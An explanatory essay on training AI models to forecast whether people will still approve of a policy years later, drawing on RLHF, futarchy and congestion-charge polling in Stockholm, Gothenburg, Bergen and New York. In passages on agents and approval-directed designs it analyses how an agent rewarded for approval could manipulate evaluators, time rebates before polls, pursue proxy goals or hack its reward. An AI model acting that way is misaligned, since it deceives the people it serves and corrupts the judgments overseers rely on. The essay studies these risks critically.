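# Training AI to predict whether people will still approve of a policy years later

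## What the method is and where it comes from

One proposal in AI safety is to train a model to predict, on the day a government or organisation adopts a policy, whether people will still approve of it years later. Suppose a city introduces a charge for driving into its centre. After one month, one year and ten years, pollsters ask residents whether the charge deserves approval. The model has to predict all three results on the first day, for example 35 per cent approval at one month, 50 at a year and 60 at ten years. The city can check the first prediction within weeks but has to wait a decade to check the last. By then, some of the people who answered the first poll will have moved away, and others will have forgotten what the streets were like without the charge.

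A policy here is a law, programme or plan whose effects unfold over months or years after someone adopts it. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "policy" for the rule by which a system chooses its actions, but "the agent's behaviour" is a clearer name for that.) A verdict is a dated record of a human judgment about whether the policy deserves approval, and the evaluators are the people whose verdicts count. The delay is the time between adoption and verdict. The verdict schedule is the list of dates on which people judge the same policy again.

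### Human feedback, forecasters and agents

The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers infer it from people's choices between outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the system against that model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's starting version.

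The reward model, r, gives every output a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A scores 2 points higher, the person should pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the scores as estimates of a hidden reward, for which human choices are partial and noisy evidence that also reflects real differences between people.

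This can take little human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had non-experts compare pairs of short clips of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics, and needed feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. But collecting people's verdicts on the driving charge after ten years means waiting ten years, and a larger budget can't shorten the wait.

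A forecaster is a model that developers train to predict verdicts and that takes no action itself. A reward model is already a simple forecaster, because it predicts what a person will say, usually within seconds of seeing something. Developers score a forecaster only on accuracy. If it predicts that 35 per cent of residents will approve of the charge and 35 per cent do, it gets a perfect score, even though the charge is unpopular.

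An agent is an AI system that chooses actions, and its reward may come from a forecaster's output. An agent rewarded for approval gains little from correctly predicting 35 per cent approval. It gains by designing a charge that people like better, or by getting the council to announce a rebate in the week before the poll. RLHF trains a forecaster and then an agent, so people easily confuse the two kinds of training. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the explicit reward model, which leaves no separate forecaster to test before the agent's behaviour starts to change.

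### The forum proposal

The idea of extending such predictions across years, and then centuries, comes from *Using Consensus Mechanisms as an approach to Alignment* (Prometheus, 2023). It was posted under a pseudonym on 11 June 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Prometheus wanted to align AI with people and also to help people agree about what they want.

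First, people all over the world settle on targets with fixed definitions and end dates, after some check that each of them is a real and distinct person. Prometheus's example is reducing malaria by a stated percentage. Other participants then predict which policies would meet the target, using a kind of prediction market where people stake money (play money, in the first tests) on what will happen. They also predict whether people will approve of a policy once it is in place.

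The goal-setting network supplies those verdicts. The first ones come perhaps minutes apart, and the gaps then widen to a year, ten years, a hundred years. There is no last date, partly because Prometheus thought deceiving people would become safe after a final verdict. An AI model trains continually on the record of the prediction network. The hope is that the model learns how approval changes from one date to the next and can extend the pattern to future dates.

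Prometheus did not settle who would carry out the winning policies. Humans might be too slow to compete with other AI systems. A large population of AI agents that police one another might keep up, but the risk would be much greater.

The training target is ambiguous. Prometheus writes that the model trains on data from the prediction network, but also that its objective is to reduce error about how people will rate policies. The network's predictions and people's eventual ratings can differ. If the bettors expect 70 per cent approval of the driving charge at ten years and residents eventually give it 45, a model fitted to the bets will have learned to predict 70. Prometheus saw at least part of this problem and warned that the model might just imitate what a network of human predictors would do.

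Prometheus worried most about proxy goals, which happen to go along with success in training and which a system ends up pursuing for their own sake. Prometheus argued that the demand for accuracy would keep correcting such goals, since there would always be new policies and early verdicts to learn from. That seems plausible for predictions one month out. The argument is much weaker at ten years, because a model can repeatedly predict first reactions correctly while its long-range predictions rely on a proxy that no verdict has yet tested.

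Prometheus gave only about a 5 per cent chance to wireheading (a system seizing control of its own reward signal) or some other form of reward hacking, and thought it more likely that people would gradually get worse at assessing what they approve of. More data would not obviously help, since the verdicts themselves would be unreliable. Overall, the post describes the approach as "kind of awful", along with most of the alternatives.

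Prometheus's 2023 reservation that the AI systems of the time were too short-sighted to model future events well now looks outdated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that produced a forecast for 2040 in five minutes, for $8, citing 212 sources. It gave a probability of 7 per cent. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 5 to 10. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will find out before 2040.

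Nobody appears to have built what Prometheus described. The post drew no comments. In a later discussion, under *Slaying the hydra toward a new game board for AI*, a reader asked what the system would look like and why governments or companies would give up power to it. Prometheus conceded that the scheme had been "my first naive approach". Prometheus had come to doubt the single AI at its centre because it might turn into an agent and wreck the arrangement, and by then leaned towards a network made up mostly of people at first, with AI systems taking a larger part over time.

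The most similar working method is a scheme for funding open-source software. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a market in which AI models and human traders predict how much credit a jury would give each software project that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. The jury checks only some of the predictions, and traders do not know which ones it will check. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment* presents the same scheme as a way to give influence only to models that predict human decisions well. It compares the scheme to a teacher who grades 100 assignments out of 1,000 and lets the model that best matches those grades mark the rest. The pilot covered about 4,300 projects, with 50 to 70 jurors and more than $170,000 to distribute. Human judgments were scarce even without a long delay, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports roughly 650 comparisons from the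 first phase.

Yeung and colleagues are also unusually explicit about juror error. They write the expected jury score as w + b, where w is a project's true share of the credit and b is the jurors' bias. A trader who knows b will account for it, so the market's prediction will include the bias. To prevent this, Yeung and colleagues suggest choosing the jurors late or hiding their identities during trading. This should help with one juror's quirks, but much less with a bias that most potential jurors share, because traders could learn it from earlier rounds.

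### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, had described a related idea in *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital. An AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh doesn't have to actually rate anything, Christiano can imagine him with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. In one version, Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh can rate past actions whenever he likes. In that version, Arthur acts on a prediction of a later judgment, which is close to what Prometheus proposed.

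The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited because he acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good ones. Late verdicts are attractive largely because they might raise this limit. Residents who could never have predicted the effects of a driving charge may be able to judge it well after living with it.

The form of the rating matters too. In an example from Christiano, Arthur reaches a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a needless stop 0.995, because it does so little harm, stopping comes out slightly ahead. A yes-or-no verdict on a policy has the same defect as the first scheme,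 because a plan that very probably works but occasionally ruins the city can still have high expected approval.

Critics objected that approval data is expensive, while data on human goals is plentiful. In *Learn policies or goals?*, also on Arbital, Christiano replied that a capable learner could infer most of what people want by watching their behaviour. It would then need only enough approval labels to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that people approve of actions that lead to outcomes they desire. This argument works well for predicting approval next month. To predict approval ten years from now, the learner also has to predict what people will desire by then. Christiano was wary of overseers reflecting for very long periods, because the thinking might change their priorities, and he considered a few hours much safer.

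A more recent essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, discusses the researcher Abram Demski's distinction between present and future approval. An agent that maximises the evaluation it will eventually receive has a reason to manipulate the evaluator. That reason is much weaker if the agent submits its plans to the evaluator's current judgment, because the current evaluator would reject a plan to brainwash them. The essay acknowledges that the current judgment has to come from a learned substitute, which may differ from the real person's. Even so, the distinction raises a difficulty for Prometheus, which deliberately counts the judgments of people in the future, because an agent would have time to influence those judgments.

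### Futarchy

The betting half of the proposal comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Futarchy* describes a form of government in which citizens vote on values and speculators bet on beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the fact. A proposed policy becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare.

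The market gets that estimate from two sets of conditional bets, one on welfare if the policy passes and one on welfare if it fails. Bets whose condition does not occur are called off. If traders put a welfare index at 104 with the driving charge and 101 without it, the charge passes. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) discusses thirty-three design issues with such a system.

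Hanson would settle the bets with an index that starts from something like GDP and perhaps adds health, leisure and the environment. Prometheus would settle them by repeatedly asking people what they think of the policy. Their answers can reflect harms that nobody thought to include in the index, but they can also reflect a brief dip in the mayor's popularity.

Optimism, a blockchain project, tried a small version of futarchy in 2025. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters used play money to pick five of 22 projects for grants by predicting how much each would increase deposits on its network over 84 days. A committee picked five from the same list. The forecasters' picks brought in about $32.5 million more than the committee's, mostly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth. The two sets of picks differed by only three projects, so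 the gap could easily be luck. The forecasts were also too high by about $200 million in total. Optimism suspects that forecasters exaggerated because they had no real money to lose, and that some participants were trying to influence the grants, which people have a reason to do whenever predictions determine a decision.

### Three difficulties

Few long-delay verdicts are available because each one takes years to collect. A model that learns to predict evaluators may learn their mistakes along with their values. The verdict on the same policy can also change over time, whatever the reason, which is known as approval drift.

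## Choosing whose approval to predict, of what, and on which dates

"Will people approve of the driving charge in ten years?" is too loose a question to train a model on. Two honest pollsters could ask it in the same week and come back with 40 and 60 per cent. Developers need a target that settles whom the pollsters ask, what they ask about and when:

A(p, g, d, I) = the share of group g that approves of policy p at delay d, given information I

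For the driving charge, p might be a £5 weekday charge, g the adults living in the city, d ten years, and I whatever those adults know by then. I covers only the evaluators' knowledge, and the forecaster has to work from what people knew on the day of adoption. The wording of the question also has to stay fixed, because changing it would change the prediction target.

### Whose approval counts

The people affected by a policy are often not the same people who can vote on it, and the two groups can disagree. Stockholm held a referendum on its congestion charge in September 2006, and 53 per cent of valid votes in the city were for keeping it. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that all the ballots combined gave a majority against the charge. That total doesn't reliably represent opinion across the region,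 because the only surrounding municipalities that held votes had centre-right majorities and opinion polls showing opposition to the charge. But developers training a forecaster to predict "the referendum result" would still need to specify which total they meant.

Forecasters can also easily misjudge what the affected people think. New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the southern part of Manhattan on 5 January 2025. According to TollRoadsNews' *Poll Shows Most New Yorkers Now Support Congestion Pricing*, adults who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the programme by 66 per cent to 32, far stronger support than among the state's voters as a whole. Support also varied by place. Third Avenue Institute's *Manhattanites & Transit Riders Strongly Support NYC Congestion Pricing, New Poll Finds* put it at 57 per cent in Manhattan and 45 per cent across the city in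 January 2025, although the poll had only 264 respondents in total, so the Manhattan sample must have been small. As NY1 pointed out, a poll of New York State voters also leaves out drivers from New Jersey, who pay the toll but cannot vote in the state.

The right group depends on the purpose. A mayor seeking re-election needs to know whether voters will approve, while someone worried about fairness needs to know whether the people who pay the charge will. A forecaster can predict approval separately for several groups if the polls reach enough people in each. The definition of g also needs a date for membership. The group could be the adults who lived in the city on the day of adoption, wherever they live now, or the adults who live there on the day of the poll. A poll of current residents would miss anyone the charge had driven out of the city.

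### What the question asks

In February 2025 the Partnership for New York City, a business group, published a poll of New York State voters with two questions about the toll. Fifty-nine per cent said President Trump should allow it to continue, but only 27 per cent supported congestion pricing and 47 per cent opposed it. A model's prediction could match one of these approval figures exactly and be 32 points off the other.

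The answers don't contradict each other, because someone can dislike the toll and still think the president should leave it alone. But the gap shows why the prediction target has to name an alternative. Residents might compare the driving charge with no charge, with a cheaper one, or with raising the same money from fuel tax. In August 2009, Stockholm pollsters asked whether the charges should go up, go down or stay as they were. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) counts the 56 per cent who wanted no change and the 18 per cent who wanted an increase as 74 per cent support. That is reasonable, but some of the 26 per cent who wanted lower charges might still have voted to keep them.

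Developers also have to choose whether to predict approval of the decision or of its outcome. They could ask people "Was the council right to adopt the charge, given what it knew?" or "Are you glad the city has the charge?" A well-planned scheme that opens just before a recession might deserve a yes to the first question but get a no to the second. Ordinary approval questions don't specify which is meant, so each respondent has to decide.

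Another choice is whether to brief residents before asking if they approve. Stockholm's traffic counters recorded about 30 per cent fewer private car trips across the charging boundary, while drivers' own accounts implied a fall of only 5 to 10 per cent. Eliasson concludes that travellers failed to notice about three quarters of the reduction. Residents who judge the charge without a briefing therefore know only part of its effect. Showing them the traffic counts first should make their verdicts better informed, but it also lets whoever writes the briefing influence those verdicts, for example by opening with the faster journeys or with the cost of the cameras. A briefed panel is also a bad guide to how an unbriefed public will vote. It would make sense to forecast briefed and unbriefed approval separately, using a smaller panel to measure the first and an ordinary poll to measure the second.

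### One number for each date

The forecaster should report a separate prediction for every date on the verdict schedule. The earlier forecast for the driving charge was 35 per cent at one month, 50 at a year and 60 at ten years, which averages about 48. A forecast that fell from 60 to 50 to 35 over the same dates would have the same average, so anyone who sees only the average can't tell whether people are expected to come to accept the charge or to regret it.

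Separate forecasts for each date are also easier to check than an average, which nobody can score until the last poll is in. How much each date should count is a value judgment that should be left to the people using the forecasts, not built into the model.

Each predicted approval share should come with a range, because the expected share can be a result that will never occur. Suppose the driving charge has a 90 per cent chance of going well, in which case 70 per cent of residents will approve, and a 10 per cent chance of going badly, in which case 10 per cent will. Expected approval is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 per cent, but actual approval will be either 70 or 10 per cent.

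A poll taken too early can capture reactions to effects that don't last. In the first month of Stockholm's congestion charge, traffic into the centre fell by 28 per cent, but from March to June it was 20 to 22 per cent below its old level, so residents polled after one month would have been judging an unusually strong effect. Counting from the start date can also overstate how long people have lived with a policy. Stockholm ran the charge as a trial from January to July 2006, switched it off for a year and brought it back in August 2007. Residents polled in December 2007, nearly two years after the start, had lived with the charge for roughly eleven months. Whoever runs the polls should fix the dates before the policy is adopted, so that nobody can later choose dates that give the result they want.

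### Stockholm, 2004 to 2013

Stockholm's road charges provide one of the best records of public opinion on a single policy at different dates. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The Green Party then agreed to support a Social Democratic national government only if Stockholm held a trial of the charges, so the mayor had to break the promise. Eliasson collected six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges. The table gives the share who said they would certainly or probably vote yes, first among all respondents and then without the undecided.

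| Survey | Yes, among everyone | Undecided | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007 | 52% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | 57% | 15% | 68% |

The treatment of undecided people can change even the direction of the trend. From 2007 to 2010, support rose by two points among people with an opinion and fell by two points among everyone. (The 2010 survey also offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know", which may have affected the answers.)

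*The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) puts support at over 45 per cent in 2004 and below 40 just before the charge began, whereas the table gives 43 and 34. The paper counts only residents of the city, while the early surveys in the table cover the whole county. Eliasson found that support was consistently three points higher in the city, and adding three points to the table's figures gives 46 and 37, which are consistent with the paper. Because the 2007 survey covered only the city, up to three points of the jump between 2006 and 2007 could also come from the change in the area surveyed.

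Börjesson and colleagues report 40 per cent support in the spring of both 2004 and 2005, then 36 per cent right before the trial. The spring polls were taken earlier than those in the table. Some of the remaining gap may come from the undecided, since including them in the total lowers the table's 2004 figure from 43 to 38 per cent. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of the Norwegian city of Bergen, cites results from a different question, in which 55 per cent of people in Stockholm county called the charge a bad or very bad idea in August 2005, and 53 per cent called it a good or very good one in April 2006. The other 45 per cent in August 2005 can't be treated as the yes vote.

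In all the series, support fell as the start date approached, jumped once charging began and then kept rising. In the city, it was over 70 per cent by 2013.

### What changed minds in Stockholm

Eliasson tested the usual explanation for the rise in support, which is that residents changed their minds after seeing the charge reduce traffic. He divided respondents into twelve segments by how much they believed the charge reduced congestion and how much they stood to lose from it, then held support within each segment at its 2004 level and let only the segments' sizes change. If growing belief in the benefits had caused the rise, this calculation should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced only a small part.

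Support had grown within every group. Among people who thought the charge brought some benefits, it rose from a low of 35 per cent to a peak of 77. It more than tripled from its lowest point among those who thought the charge had no effect, and also more than tripled among the drivers who paid most often, from 15 per cent to 53. Belief in the benefits rose a little in 2006 and had dropped back to about its 2004 level by 2010, but support did not fall with it.

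At any one time, people who expected to gain from the charge, or who believed it worked, were much more likely to support it. A model trained on a single survey would learn this real relationship between belief and approval, but would wrongly predict that approval would fall when belief fell. Good traffic forecasts would not have prevented this error. Planners in Stockholm had predicted a 16 per cent drop in traffic across the boundary during charging hours, and the actual drop was 20 per cent.

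Eliasson thinks the best explanation is that people came to associate the charge with different things. Few people have feelings about the efficient use of road space, so they judge the charge by their attitude to something more familiar, such as taxes or the environment. During the fight over the trial, they associated it with hostility to cars and a broken promise. After the referendum, the centre-right parties adopted the charge and set aside the revenue for a motorway bypass, and people came to see it as a dull technical matter. This fits the odd finding that, before the trial, support had fallen most among people who did not expect to pay. But it is an after-the-fact interpretation, and Eliasson admits that parts are speculative. The measure of belief may also be unreliable, because what people count as "some benefits" can change once they get used to lighter traffic.

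### Gothenburg and Bergen

A forecaster trained only on Stockholm could overestimate how much people grow to like congestion charges. Gothenburg introduced one in January 2013, with the same technology and national administration as Stockholm's. Support was just over 30 per cent in 2011 and 27 per cent shortly before the charge began. It rose afterwards, as it had in Stockholm, but 55 per cent voted to abolish the charge in a referendum in September 2014. A poll taken just after the referendum found 51 per cent in favour of the charge.

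Börjesson and Kristoffersson offer two possible reasons for the mismatch between the poll and the referendum. The 22 per cent of poll respondents who were undecided may have leaned towards abolition, or people who liked the charge may have been more willing to answer the poll. A forecaster who predicted 50 per cent support would have seemed about right when scored against the poll but too optimistic when scored against the referendum.

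By March 2016 support was falling again. The city had raised the peak charge by 22 per cent in January 2015 to pay for construction projects. The largest was the West Link, a rail tunnel whose expected benefits were less than half its cost, and support for the tunnel was falling too. People asked about the charge may therefore have been judging the higher rate or the tunnel. If p means "the charge as adopted in 2013", nobody could judge it after 2014, because it no longer existed. The forecaster needs either a rule that later amendments count as part of the policy or a separate forecast for each amendment. Stockholm has a similar problem from 2016, when the peak charge rose by 75 per cent. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* describes support as slipping slightly after the two systems were revised.

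In February 2016, Bergen raised its rush-hour toll by 80 per cent and cut the toll at other times by 24 per cent. The Bergen study used five telephone surveys of at least 600 people each, two before the change and three after it, the last of them two years on. Delays fell enough to save drivers more than 7,000 hours a day, but overall support did not rise. Support did tend to be higher in the boroughs where delays had fallen most. Opinion had shifted sharply after the city opened its first ring of toll booths in 1986. At the opening, 13 per cent were in favour and 54 per cent against, and within a year 50 per cent were in favour and 36.5 per cent against.

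### New York, 2024 to 2026

New York's polls appear to show the same rise in support for a congestion toll as Stockholm's. In December 2024, a month before tolling began, a Siena College poll found that 29 per cent of the state's voters supported the toll and 51 per cent opposed it. In March 2025, Siena found 33 per cent for keeping the toll and 40 per cent for eliminating it. The change was larger in New York City, where Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll Support for Congestion Pricing Keeps Rising* (2025) reports that voters went from 56 to 32 against the toll in December to 42 to 35 in favour in March. Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) describes New York's voters as disliking the toll until they felt its benefits.

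But Siena had changed the question. In December it asked whether voters supported or opposed Governor Hochul's reintroduction of a $9 toll. In March it gave them Hochul's view that the toll was working and should stay, then Trump's view that it was an unfair tax on commuters, and asked whether the toll should remain or go. Trump is unpopular in New York City, so putting his name on one side of the question could change how people there answered without changing their view of the toll.

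Polls with plainer wording show hardly any movement in those first weeks. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found city voters against the toll by 54 per cent to 41 in March 2025. Seven years earlier, it had found them against the idea by 52 to 42, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Statewide, the Partnership found 27 per cent support in February 2025, almost the same as the 29 per cent Siena found in December. Much of the apparent shift in opinion by March may therefore have come from the new wording.

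Siena kept the new question for the next two rounds, so the three results are comparable. According to the Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), the share who wanted the toll to remain was 33 per cent in March, 39 in May and 37 in June, while the share who wanted it gone was 40, 41 and 44. The June poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points either way. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) described the May result as a sign that the toll was climbing out of the "Valley of Political Death", a nickname for the slump in support before such schemes begin. A month later, both shares were within a few points of their earlier levels, and the three polls are too noisy to establish a trend.

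There is little evidence from after the first anniversary. Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing*, an advocacy group's review of the first year, cites an unnamed poll in which 57 per cent of city residents wanted the toll to continue. That figure is better compared with the Partnership's February 2025 poll than with the 41 per cent, because both polls asked about continuing the toll. In the February poll, about six in ten city voters already said Trump should let the toll continue, so approval on this question may not have moved at all. New Yorkers may well have warmed to the toll since, but we can't tell from these polls by how much.

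### Why approval moves

Approval of a policy can drift for several reasons, and a forecaster that confuses them will extrapolate the wrong trend. The simplest reason is news about the policy's outcomes. In August 2026, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues) estimated that New York's toll had raised traffic speeds inside the zone by 11 per cent, with little effect on air quality or consumer spending. Residents polled in the toll's first weeks could not have known this. These findings should increase support among people who wanted faster traffic and disappoint those who wanted cleaner air.

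People can come to approve of a policy as they get used to it, even if they learn nothing new about it. They often prefer whatever arrangement is already in place, a tendency called status quo bias. Before a road charge starts, they think about the money they would lose, but once it is running, removing it would mean losing the lighter traffic. Börjesson and Kristoffersson cite earlier work that attributes the first rise in support in Gothenburg mainly to this bias. Stockholm's residents showed a similar preference in 2013, when over 70 per cent supported the existing charges but only 47 per cent wanted to extend them to a bypass that was still free. People may also come to accept a policy they cannot stop. Börjesson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants were more favourable to road charges when the researchers led them to believe that the charges were certain to come.

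Turnover changes the verdict without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a fifth of the public leaves and newcomers take their place. If 50 per cent of the leavers approved and 80 per cent of the newcomers do, approval rises by

0.2 × (80 − 50) = 6 percentage points

whatever the other four fifths think, as long as they don't change their minds. Over ten years, through deaths, moves and young people reaching voting age, a city could easily replace that many people. Over a few months it can't. In Eliasson's surveys, the yes share rose by about 19 points between late 2005 and April 2006. Even if a fifth of the population had been replaced in that time, newcomers would have had to be 95 points more favourable than leavers, so most of that rise must have come from people who stayed.

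People's values can also change. A resident may come to care more about clean air than about cheap driving, and so judge the same charge differently even if its effects haven't changed. This is hard to distinguish from the process Eliasson describes, in which people keep their values but associate the charge with a different one. The difference matters for long forecasts because a lasting change in values should affect verdicts on many policies, while a new association might affect only one and could disappear in the next political fight. Whether models can forecast changes in values at all needs to be tested.

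Campaigners may persuade people through any of these routes, by spreading news, changing what people care about or changing what the charge stands for. The share of newspaper articles about the Stockholm trial that were positive rose from 3 to 42 per cent between autumn 2005 and spring 2006. Journalists may have been leading public opinion or following it, and the polls can't show which.

Changed wording is the easiest cause to remove. Pollsters who introduce a new question can still ask half the sample the old one for a round or two and measure the difference. To separate population turnover from changed minds, they can poll both the same people and a fresh sample of current residents on each date. Asking what respondents believe the policy has done helps identify the effect of news. Habituation and changed values are harder to distinguish, because both can happen slowly, in the same people,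 while the facts stay the same.

### Whether later verdicts are better

The proposal depends on the idea that people judge a policy better after living with it. Sometimes they do, as when drivers who had feared gridlock on Stockholm's ring roads could see that it had not happened. But people can also lose information over time. In 2011, more Stockholm residents than ever said the charge had no effect, although its measured effect on traffic had stayed roughly constant for five years. Eliasson points out that 20 to 25 per cent of the workforce change or start jobs in any year and 15 to 20 per cent of the population move, so fewer and fewer people have a "before" to compare with. Approval in these surveys was highest when residents' belief about the effect on traffic, one of the main beliefs behind their approval, was least accurate.

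People also misremember their past opinions. In 2006, 29 per cent of those surveyed were yes voters who said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When people were asked again in 2007 about the same period, only 13 per cent said so, which is less than the 19-point rise in the share of people intending to vote yes. A later survey that asks residents what they used to think therefore cannot replace a poll taken at the time.

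Knowing how a decision turned out can distort people's judgment of it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles made under uncertainty, along with their results. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well, even though those who were asked said that results should not count. This suggests that people judging a policy years later would be too generous to a reckless council that got lucky and too harsh on a careful one that did not. A forecaster that predicted their judgments accurately would learn the same bias.

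Hindsight bias makes this worse. In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), people estimated how likely various outcomes of little-known historical events had been. Those who had learned what happened gave that outcome a higher probability, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Residents who have watched a charge fail will tend to think the council should have foreseen the failure.

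Some good results also go unnoticed. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, even though the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Waiting longer to ask people might not fix this, because a family whose house did not flood has no flood to remember. An agent rewarded for late approval could therefore learn to neglect flood prevention and spend generously on relief afterwards.

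A partial remedy is to record, on the day of adoption, what the council knew: the traffic forecasts, the costs, the options it rejected and how likely it thought each result was. Years later, evaluators can judge separately whether the decision was reasonable given that record and whether they like the result. The forecaster predicts both judgments. A council can then learn that residents dislike how the charge turned out but still think adopting it was reasonable.

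The record alone will not remove the bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments had the relevant facts, and the results still swayed them. A stronger version gives the record to some evaluators without telling them what happened. If 70 per cent of them think the decision was reasonable, compared with 50 per cent of those who know it went badly, knowing the result accounts for up to 20 points, provided the groups are otherwise alike. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since a bad result can reveal a warning that the council left out of its own record. Residents who have driven past the toll cameras for ten years already know what happened, so the uninformed evaluators would have to come from another city, and predicting their approval is not the same as predicting the residents' approval.

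## Collecting verdicts that take years to arrive

Suppose a research group begins in 2027 to follow 200 newly adopted policies a year, polling people about each one after one year and again after ten. By the end of 2040 it will have 2,600 one-year verdicts, one for each policy adopted from 2027 to 2039. The first ten-year verdicts will arrive in 2037, and by the end of 2040 the group will have only 800, all on policies adopted from 2027 to 2030. If a city asks in 2041 how people will feel about a new driving charge in ten years, the forecaster will have to rely on ten-year verdicts about policies designed more than a decade earlier.

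### What 800 verdicts are worth

Those 800 verdicts contain less information than the number suggests, because they aren't independent. Everyone who answers a ten-year poll in 2038 will be living through the same economy, and a recession that year could lower approval of 200 policies at once, including policies that had nothing to do with it. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. If m verdicts arrive in the same year, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), their average is about as reliable as the average of

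m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. With 200 verdicts and a modest correlation of 0.05, that comes to about 18 a year, or 73 over the four years. Following 2,000 policies a year instead of 200 would raise the total only to 79, so a bigger budget soon stops helping. Even 73 is generous, since it treats the four years as unrelated, and a policy adopted in 2027 shares seven of its ten years with one adopted in 2030.

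The loss is smaller when the goal is to rank policies. A recession that lowers approval of every policy by five points makes it harder to learn how high approval will be, but it doesn't change how the policies rank. So a forecaster should learn more from the 800 verdicts about which of two policies will be more popular than about whether either will reach 50 per cent approval. Polling in several countries would also help, except when a pandemic or financial crisis affects them all at once.

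Developers can use one-year verdicts, which are more plentiful, as surrogates (early measurements that stand in for later ones). But someone still has to collect enough ten-year verdicts to find out how well the one-year verdicts stand in for them.

### Policies nobody adopts

When a council rejects a driving charge, nobody can find out how residents would have judged it after living with it. These missing verdicts would do little harm if councils adopted policies at random, but councils tend to adopt the ones they expect people to accept.

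Imagine 100 cities that each consider a charge. In 50 of them, 60 per cent of residents would approve of it after ten years, and in the other 50 only 30 per cent would. Councillors know their own cities fairly well, so 45 of the friendlier cities adopt the charge and only 5 of the others do. Average approval in the cities with a charge is

(45 × 60 + 5 × 30) / 50 = 57 per cent

while the average across all 100 would have been 45. A forecaster trained on the adopted charges would be 12 points too optimistic if a national government asked what would happen if it imposed the charge everywhere. The bias would mostly disappear if the forecaster had all the information the councillors had, because it could then tell the two kinds of city apart. But councillors learn a lot from conversations that nobody writes down.

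When a policy is repealed, later verdicts on it are also lost. Stockholm's polls from 2007 onwards record opinion about a working congestion charge only because the city's voters chose to keep it. If they had abolished it, a dataset of surviving charges would have excluded Stockholm, and the dataset's average approval after ten years would have been higher as a result. Pollsters can reduce this bias by continuing to ask about a policy after its repeal, although they would then be measuring people's memory of the policy.

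The gap could get worse once councils start to use the forecasts. If a forecaster wrongly predicts 25 per cent approval and the council drops the plan, no verdict will correct the mistake, whereas if it wrongly predicts 70 per cent and the council goes ahead, residents' verdicts will correct it. Over time, the forecaster's remaining errors would mostly be underestimates of approval for policies that people would have approved of. Councils could prevent this by holding a lottery among borderline proposals and adopting the winners whatever the forecast. Voters might reasonably object to living under a policy adopted to collect data. A short trial like Stockholm's is easier to defend, but it provides only early verdicts if the council then ends the policy.

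### Old polls

Archived polls let researchers study later opinion without waiting years for it. A researcher can look up what people in Stockholm thought in 2011 of a congestion charge that began in 2006, or how opinion in Bergen changed in the year after its toll ring opened in 1986. Archived polls have the same problems of wording and coverage as any comparison over time. They also over-represent controversial policies, because pollsters seldom ask about uncontroversial ones, such as a new drainage scheme.

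A more serious problem is that a modern language model's training data probably includes the outcomes. If developers ask the model to predict Stockholm's 2011 poll from what people knew in 2005, it can get the answer right by recalling the result. Training would then reward recall. The model's errors would shrink, which would look like progress, but it would have learned nothing that helps it predict opinion of a charge adopted in 2027, because no text yet contains that result.

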